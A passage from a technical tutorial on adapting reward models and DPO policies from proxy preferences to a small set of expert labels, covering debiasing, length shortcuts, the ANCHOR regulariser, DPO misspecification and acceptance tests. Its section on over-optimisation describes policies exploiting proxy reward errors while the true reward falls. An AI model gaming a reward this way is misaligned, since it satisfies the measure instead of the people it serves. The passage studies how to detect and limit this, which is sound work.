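Debiasing closed most of the gap, but random flips are easier to correct than a systematic error such as preferring long answers. Much like the flattened proxy discussed earlier, they weaken every preference without reversing any. The comparison also omits DPO trained on only the correct fifth of the labels. Since 40% disagreement is far above the threshold just described, this simpler method might have done as well or better, unless the policy overfitted the smaller dataset.

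Xia and colleagues propose another method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), for developers who doubt the Bradley-Terry model. It estimates how often the expert would prefer the new policy's responses to those of a reference policy. The proxy supplies a first estimate, and the expert's labels correct it:

$$\hat P(\pi) = \hat P_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \widehat{\text{bias}}(\pi)$$

The estimate remains accurate if either the proxy's preference probabilities or the model of how the expert's responses arose is correct. Xia and colleagues prove that the estimate reaches the lowest variance possible for a broad class of estimators when there are far more proxy labels than expert labels.

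But DIPO needs a judge for new responses at every training step, which is practical when the judge is a language model but not when the judges are student doctors. It also reweights the expert's pairs by how likely the new policy is to generate them. If the policy makes every token of a 100-token response 5% more likely, the weight is $1.05^{100} \approx 131$. The theory requires bounded weights. In practice the method clips large ones, which can bring back some of the bias.

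Direct correction is preferable to a shared representation if the proxy's answers are already close to the expert's. The two-step estimator is suited to cases where the features are known and only a few have the wrong weight. Debiased DPO is suited to cases where a cheap automatic judge agrees with the expert on most pairs and can also label every pair the expert labeled. The student doctors' answers are far from the expert's, so debiasing would have to use the expert's few labels to cancel each wrong recommendation, whereas an adapter can ignore the wrong recommendations.

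### A decision table

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Its label counts are approximate and assume a language model with a few thousand features. Near a boundary between two options, the developer should try both and choose the one with the lower loss on held-out expert labels.

| True comparisons | Proxy makes the distinctions that matter | Proxy misses some of them | Old objective must survive as well |
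|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Keep the proxy, or fit a weighted combination of a few proxy scores | Collect more labels or find a better proxy | Keep the proxy model unchanged |
| 50 to 1,000 | Small adapter with a penalty towards the proxy; use an $\ell_1$ penalty if only a few known features have the wrong weight | Penalised head on the base model's features, or a low-rank update | Frozen body with one head per objective; for a policy, one removable adapter per objective |
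| 1,000 to 10,000 | Fit a new head first, then test whether a low-rank update or full fine-tuning improves it | Full fine-tuning, after training on unlabelled responses from the target domain | Low-rank update, with old comparisons mixed into the training if they are available |
| More than 10,000 | Full fine-tuning from the proxy model | Full fine-tuning and training from scratch, compared on held-out labels | Joint training on all objectives, with a separate head for each |

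## How transfer fails and how to test for it

The decision table assumes that the developer knows whether the proxy makes the distinctions that matter. Often they find out only after fitting an adapter. Disappointing accuracy can have several causes, and more expert labels fix only some of them, so it helps to find the cause before asking the doctor to label more data.

### The features lack a distinction

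Suppose an ideal model could predict 90% of the expert's choices, but the frozen features don't distinguish morning headaches from evening ones, and patients with these headaches make up a fifth of the comparisons. If the expert wants a blood test for half of these patients and painkillers for the other half, an adapter on these features will be right only about half the time on them. Its overall accuracy levels off at $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 82\%$, however many labels it is trained on. Full fine-tuning can change the features, so it usually starts with lower accuracy but keeps improving after the adapter has stopped, and the crossing of their learning curves is the symptom of this failure.

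A plateau in the adapter's learning curve doesn't by itself show that transfer has failed. An inconsistent expert also causes a plateau, but that limits full fine-tuning just as much. Too strong a regularization penalty causes one too, so before concluding that transfer has failed, the developer should loosen the penalty and try a small nonlinear network on the same features.

A more direct test needs no expert labels. The developer writes 100 morning and 100 evening complaints, attaches the same two responses (the blood test and the painkillers) to each, and trains a linear classifier on the frozen features to tell morning complaints from evening ones. For a reward model, the classifier's input should be the difference between the two responses' features, because a feature that records only "morning" has the same value for both responses. Such a feature cancels in the Bradley-Terry model,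 so a linear head cannot use it. The head needs a feature whose difference between the two responses changes with the time of day. The classifier should also have no intercept, because the head has none on feature differences.

If the classifier fails on the last layer, the developer can look for the time of day in earlier layers. Finding "morning" on its own is enough there, since later layers can still combine it with the response. If an earlier layer does encode it, the developer can next try a low-rank update above that layer. If that doesn't work, the remaining options are full fine-tuning or new proxy labels from raters who notice the difference.

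### The features carry a shortcut

A shortcut is a property that predicts the labels but isn't what the expert cares about. Length is the usual example. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the preferred response is the longer one in six public datasets. The share is 59% in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 56% in two other helpfulness datasets, but only 43%, 38% and 34% in three harmlessness datasets. A model that learns "longer is better" from the helpfulness datasets will be wrong more often than right on the harmlessness datasets.

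Average accuracy can hide this. An adapter might be right on 90% of pairs where the longer answer won and on 53% of pairs where the shorter one won. If the longer answer won in 59% of pairs, the adapter's overall accuracy is 75%, which looks respectable. If the longer answer won in only 34%, the same adapter's accuracy falls to 66%. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups takes no extra effort and exposes the problem immediately.

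Whether a new head can correct for the shortcut depends on how the features store it. In the three-feature example, correctness and length are separate features, so the head only has to lower the weight on length. If the body outputs only their sum, no head can separate them. Intermediate cases resemble the nearly parallel objectives discussed earlier. With the features $u_1 = \text{correctness} + \text{length}$ and $u_2 = \text{correctness} + 1.1 \times \text{length}$, the combination $11u_1 - 10u_2$ recovers correctness but multiplies independent errors by about 15. A penalised head trained on 200 labels will not learn such weights, so in practice it cannot separate correctness from length.

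Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found reason for optimism in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They studied image classifiers that relied on backgrounds, for example by recognising waterbirds partly from the water behind them. They froze each network except for its last layer, which they retrained on a small set of images where every combination of bird and background was equally common. On standard benchmarks, this worked about as well as methods that train the whole network to avoid relying on the background. The networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds too during ordinary training, but their original last layers gave the background too much weight.

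*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that, on medical images, retraining the last layer can raise accuracy in the worst-served group but still leave the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. This would be expected if some of the shortcut is fused with the signal.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe provide evidence from text in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They wanted to predict which statements a person would endorse from something that person had written. Text embeddings seem suited to this because people who agree often use similar words. To separate opinion from wording, they built 875 "hard triplets", each containing a person's statement, a paraphrase with the same opinion in different words, and a near-copy with the opposite opinion. In one, the person wrote that something "should be legal", and the near-copy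 changed little more than "legal" to "illegal".

They also fine-tuned each encoder with a low-rank update on synthetic triplets of this kind. The table shows how often each encoder placed the statement closer to the one its writer preferred, before and after tuning.

| Encoder | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% → 68.6% | 48.3% → 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% → 63.0% | 26.7% → 78.7% |
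| BGE-large | 59.2% → 61.1% | 6.3% → 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% → 58.6% | 8.2% → 27.4% |

The untuned encoders did better than chance on real votes largely because wording and opinion are correlated in that data. When the two conflicted, BGE-large followed the wording 94% of the time.

Yet at least one frozen encoder did contain information about opinion. Blair and colleagues left Sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes to fit a separate linear map to 20 dimensions for each discussion topic. The map reached 77.6% on votes by new participants and 81.1% on the hard triplets, none of which were used to train it. With about 50 labelled triplets, it overtook the tuned encoder on real votes. A nonlinear network did worse, reaching 73.5% and 66.5% respectively.

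The 77.6% may be partly due to popular statements, since the new participants probably voted on many of the statements in the training data. The hard triplets contain newly written statements, so the result on them is better evidence that opinion and wording were separable. Blair and colleagues did not report the same test for BGE-large or all-mpnet-base, whose accuracy stayed below a third even after tuning. Those encoders may have represented opinion and wording inseparably, or the tuning may have been too weak.

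A developer can correct a separable shortcut in a reward model by refitting the head on comparisons in which the longer answer wins about half the time. If the gap between the two groups of pairs persists as more balanced labels are added, the developer has to change the features, either with a low-rank update or by adding counterfactual pairs to the proxy stage.

The correction can go too far. Blair and colleagues stopped training early because their triplets always reward different wording. In their analysis, the loss is still falling when the weight on wording reaches zero, so full training would make the weight negative and the model would prefer unfamiliar wording. Fitting an adapter only to pairs where the longer answer loses, as in PreferenceHack's length test, carries the same risk.

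### The adapter works only on familiar prompts

An adapter can fit the expert's labels for the right reasons and still do badly on other kinds of prompts. Le and colleagues studied this in weak-to-strong training, where a small model labels data for a larger one, so its labels act as a kind of proxy preference. They trained a teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters on the correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student only on the teacher's labels. They then tested the student on the same dataset and, without further training, on two other datasets about the same broad quality. Across six datasets and two model families, this gave 24 tests of transfer to unfamiliar data.

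The table shows the Llama models with HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, as the training source. For the last two rows, Le and colleagues froze the student's features and replaced its head with a new linear one fitted to the correct HelpSteer3 labels.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.03% | 52.96% | 63.89% |
| Student | 75.74% | 54.42% | 68.69% |
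| Student with ANCHOR | 77.60% | 61.15% | 71.82% |
| Large model with correct labels | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |
| New head on the student's features | 71.07% | 55.06% | 69.33% |
| New head on the ANCHOR student's features | 75.19% | 59.95% | 70.25% |

The student beat its teacher on familiar data but was close to guessing on Anthropic's data. Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels pulls the features towards the source dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises this movement. For each response, it adds the average squared distance between the student's last-layer features and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model:

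$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $d$ is the number of features. The penalty adds about 14% to training time. It is useful whenever training changes the features, as in the proxy stage or a low-rank update, but has no effect when training only a new head on frozen features.

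Simpler restraints helped less consistently than ANCHOR. On Anthropic's data, early stopping raised accuracy over the plain student by 2.3 points and a penalty on weight changes by 2.7, compared with 6.7 for ANCHOR. But on UltraFeedback, the weight penalty beat ANCHOR by about a point. With a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR lowered accuracy on Anthropic's data from 59.4% to 56.8%. The weakest of three values of $\lambda$ did best or tied for best in all nine comparisons, so an even weaker penalty might have done better.

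Weak labels explain only a small part of the failure. Averaged over the 24 transfers, the plain student trailed a large model trained on the target dataset's own labels by 6.37 points. With correct source labels, the student still trailed by 5.22 points. ANCHOR reduced the other 1.15 points, which came from weak labels, to 0.23. Expert labels on prompts like the target's therefore help a developer more than a better regulariser does. In the Llama case, training on correct HelpSteer3 labels gave 61% on Anthropic's data, while training on Anthropic's own labels gave 73%.

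Some of that difference may come from the raters rather than from a failure of transfer. The datasets have different raters with different standards, so a model could learn one group's preferences perfectly and still disagree with another group. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by having the same expert judge both the familiar and the unfamiliar prompts.

#### Similar features can hold different information

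ANCHOR keeps features close to the pretrained ones, which Le and colleagues confirmed with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. But a high CKA does not show that the information about preferences survived, because CKA reflects all the variation in the features and a preference may depend on very little of it. For example, if there are 100 independent features with equal variance and only one determines the expert's choices, deleting that one leaves a linear CKA of $\sqrt{99/100} = 0.995$ with the original, but a head trained on the rest can do no better than chance. Keeping only that feature gives a CKA of 0.1, although a head can still predict the choices as well as it could from all 100.

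In the experiment, the strongest penalty kept the features closest to those of the pretrained model but gave lower accuracy than the weakest penalty.

The new heads in the table test directly for preference information in the features. With ANCHOR features, they gained 4.12 points on HelpSteer3, 4.89 on Anthropic's data and 0.92 on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback gain is within sampling error because the test has only 1,728 pairs. On HelpSteer3, each new head did worse than the student's own head on the same model, even though the new head had correct labels. The features therefore contained more preference information than the new heads extracted, and a low score on such a test shows only that this particular fit failed. The comparison also lacks a new head on the original pretrained features, so the gains don't show whether ANCHOR preserved old information or helped the model learn more.

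### A restricted policy reverses preferences

The failures so far concern the features or the data. A policy adapter can also go wrong with good features and unlimited labels, because it is too small to express what the expert wants. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then looks for the nearest reward that the policy can express:

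$$\min_{r \in \mathcal R}\ \sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^\dagger(a \succ a') \,\|\, P_r(a \succ a')\big)$$

The set $\mathcal R$ contains the implicit rewards of all the policies the adapter can produce, $P^\dagger$ is the expert's probability of choosing $a$ over $a'$, and $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of comparisons between them in the dataset. If $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, the counts don't matter in the limit of infinite data. Otherwise, they determine which errors remain after DPO training.

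Their example has three unnamed responses and one adjustable number, $\theta$. Suppose the responses are medical advice, with true rewards of 3 for a blood test, 2 for rest and 1 for painkillers. The policy's probabilities for these are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, respectively, and the reference policy has $\theta = 0$. So the adapter can only move probability towards the blood test and away from rest, or the reverse.

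The expert prefers rest to painkillers, and the policy can match this preference only if $\theta$ increases, which also makes the blood test less likely. DPO still raises $\theta$ if most comparisons are between rest and painkillers. The following figures are for $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data.

| Training | Blood test | Rest | Painkillers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
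| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs compare rest with painkillers, 5% each for the others | 16% | 54% | 30% | 1.87 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the third row, training on the expert's perfectly representative choices makes the policy worse. If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal begins once comparisons of rest with painkillers make up more than about 65% of the data.

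Ordinary validation would miss this failure because the reversed policy ranks rest above painkillers, which is correct for 90% of the pairs in a test set with the same mixture. The developer should therefore report accuracy by type of pair and check whether the expert's favourite answers have become more or less likely than under the reference policy. The developer can also refit the adapter with equal total weight on each type of pair. If this changes which response ranks first, the adapter is probably too small, and the simplest remedy is a larger one.

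Gopalan and colleagues propose another remedy, AuxDPO, which keeps the policy small but uses a richer reward in the loss. It adds a free number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty pushes the average of $\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ towards zero, to keep these numbers from fitting the part of the reward that the policy can express.

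In the example, this condition means that the blood test and rest must have the same $\delta$. The true rewards of 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to 2, 1 and 0, and the only way to write these is

$$(2, 1, 0) = 0.5 \times (1, -1, 0) + (1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0)$$

The first part gives $\theta = -0.5$ when $\beta = 1$, and the second part holds the extra numbers. The result no longer depends on how common each pair is. The blood test gets 51%, compared with 66% under reinforcement learning, because the method matches reinforcement learning only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference.

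AuxDPO may be harder to use with 200 labels. If every comparison has two new responses, the method adds 400 extra numbers. With an eight-parameter adapter, these numbers can generally satisfy the method's condition and fit all 200 choices without any change to the policy, so the developer would also have to limit their magnitude.

In their main test, Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These experiments used full fine-tuning and mostly measured factual knowledge, so they support the method in general but do not test it with a small adapter.

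Replacing DPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward helps only if the reward model can express more than the policy can. Gopalan and colleagues compare DPO with reinforcement learning on an accurately learned reward, but a reward model with an equally restricted head fits its scores by the same weighted projection as DPO and can reverse the same preference.

### Optimisation finds the remaining errors

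A reward model that passes every test on ordinary responses can still be open to reward hacking once a policy trains against it.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against three proxy reward models of different quality and scored the results with a separate gold reward model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did. The first proxy, a small public reward model, agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of 5,000 response pairs. The second was the same model fine-tuned on comparisons from a set of 20,000 that the gold model had labelled, and it agreed on 85.7%. The third, a larger public model, agreed on 95.2%.

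If the true reward and the proxy's error were independent and normally distributed, 73.6% agreement would mean that about 46% of any gain in proxy reward was real. The share would be 81% at 85.7% agreement and 98% at 95.2% agreement. Under these assumptions, however, further optimisation never lowers the true reward. A decline requires errors that grow especially large among the highest-scoring responses, and agreement on ordinary pairs is a poor measure of those errors.

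In the experiments, over-optimisation was most visible with the proxy that had 73.6% agreement. All the training methods gave similar results with the proxy that had 95.2% agreement. The proxies also differ in size and training data, so agreement may not be the only reason for the difference.

The 85.7% proxy most resembles an adapted reward model because it had already learned from thousands of true labels. Even so, with several methods the gold reward peaked and then levelled off or declined while the proxy reward kept rising. With GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, the gold reward peaked at 1.27 above its starting value.

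Wang and colleagues propose a method that allows for errors in the proxy. It assumes that the true rewards for a prompt differ from the proxy's by at most $\delta$ in total, and it minimises the worst-case regret. Regret is the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same true rewards. Standard robust optimisation maximises the worst-case reward instead, which tends to spread probability too widely. For example, if three responses have proxy scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $\delta = 2$, the standard method gives the top two 50% each, while minimising regret gives them 75% and 25%.

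The method adds a bonus to the proxy scores of sampled responses and increases $\delta$ as the policy moves away from its starting point. It reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 0.94 for averaging five reward models and 0.79 for standard robust optimisation. Wang and colleagues describe tuning their method's settings on prompts scored by the gold model, which may somewhat inflate its advantage over GRPO.

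A developer has no gold model, so they need the expert to find the peak. At regular intervals during training, the expert can compare 100 responses from the current policy with responses to the same prompts from an earlier checkpoint. If the two are equally good, the current policy will win about 50 comparisons, and 60 or more wins would be fairly clear evidence of progress. If it wins fewer than half while the proxy reward is still rising, the developer should stop training. The developer can then use the new comparisons to refit the adapter, since they cover the responses where its errors do the most harm.

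### An acceptance test

Before using an adapted model, the developer should run a final test on expert comparisons set aside for this purpose. They should also set the pass marks before seeing any results.

1. Collect 200 held-out comparisons on new prompts of the familiar kind. If the adapter and the unadapted proxy disagree on 30% of these pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 4 points. The adapter should therefore win by at least 8.

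2. Build a shifted set from prompts that resemble actual use, with responses from a different model. The same expert should judge them. Labels are expensive here, and only pairs that the adapter and the proxy rank differently can show which is better. The developer can score thousands of unlabelled pairs with both models and send the expert 100 of those on which they disagree. The adapter should be right on at least 60. If the two models disagree on 30% of all pairs, these 100 labels are as informative about the difference as 333 random ones.

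3. Match pairs on the suspected shortcut. For length, the expert judges 100 pairs whose responses differ by less than 10% in length, so that a preference for long answers cannot help. This isn't sufficient, because an adapter that also recognises correct answers can pass even if length dominates its scores elsewhere. The developer should therefore have a language model pad the worse answer in each pair without adding content, and count how often the adapter changes its ranking. Padding the better answer instead reveals an adapter that has learned to prefer short answers. The expert needs to check only a sample of the padded pairs to confirm that the preference is unchanged.

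4. Draw learning curves as in the pilot, but for the adapter, full fine-tuning and training from scratch, using the same subsets of comparisons for all three. The developer should plot the loss on the familiar and matched sets separately, since a method can improve on one while getting worse on the other. The shifted pairs are unsuitable for this because the developer chose them by where two of the models disagree. A random sample of shifted prompts would allow a third curve.

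| Learning curves | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter has the lowest loss and is still improving | The features transfer, and the head needs more data | Use the adapter and buy more expert labels |
| Adapter levels off and full fine-tuning overtakes it | The features lack a distinction or contain a fused shortcut | Try a low-rank update, then full fine-tuning |
| Training from scratch matches the adapter at every size | The proxy labels added little to pretraining | Stop buying proxy labels from this pool |
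| All three level off at the same loss | The expert's own inconsistency probably sets the limit | Have the expert judge some pairs twice before buying more |

These tests take about 400 expert comparisons, twice as many as training the adapter took. A developer who can't collect that many could halve the shifted set, but the adapter would then have to be right on 32 of 50 disagreements. If the adapter fails and the developer changes it because of the result, the next version needs new test pairs, because the old ones have influenced its design.
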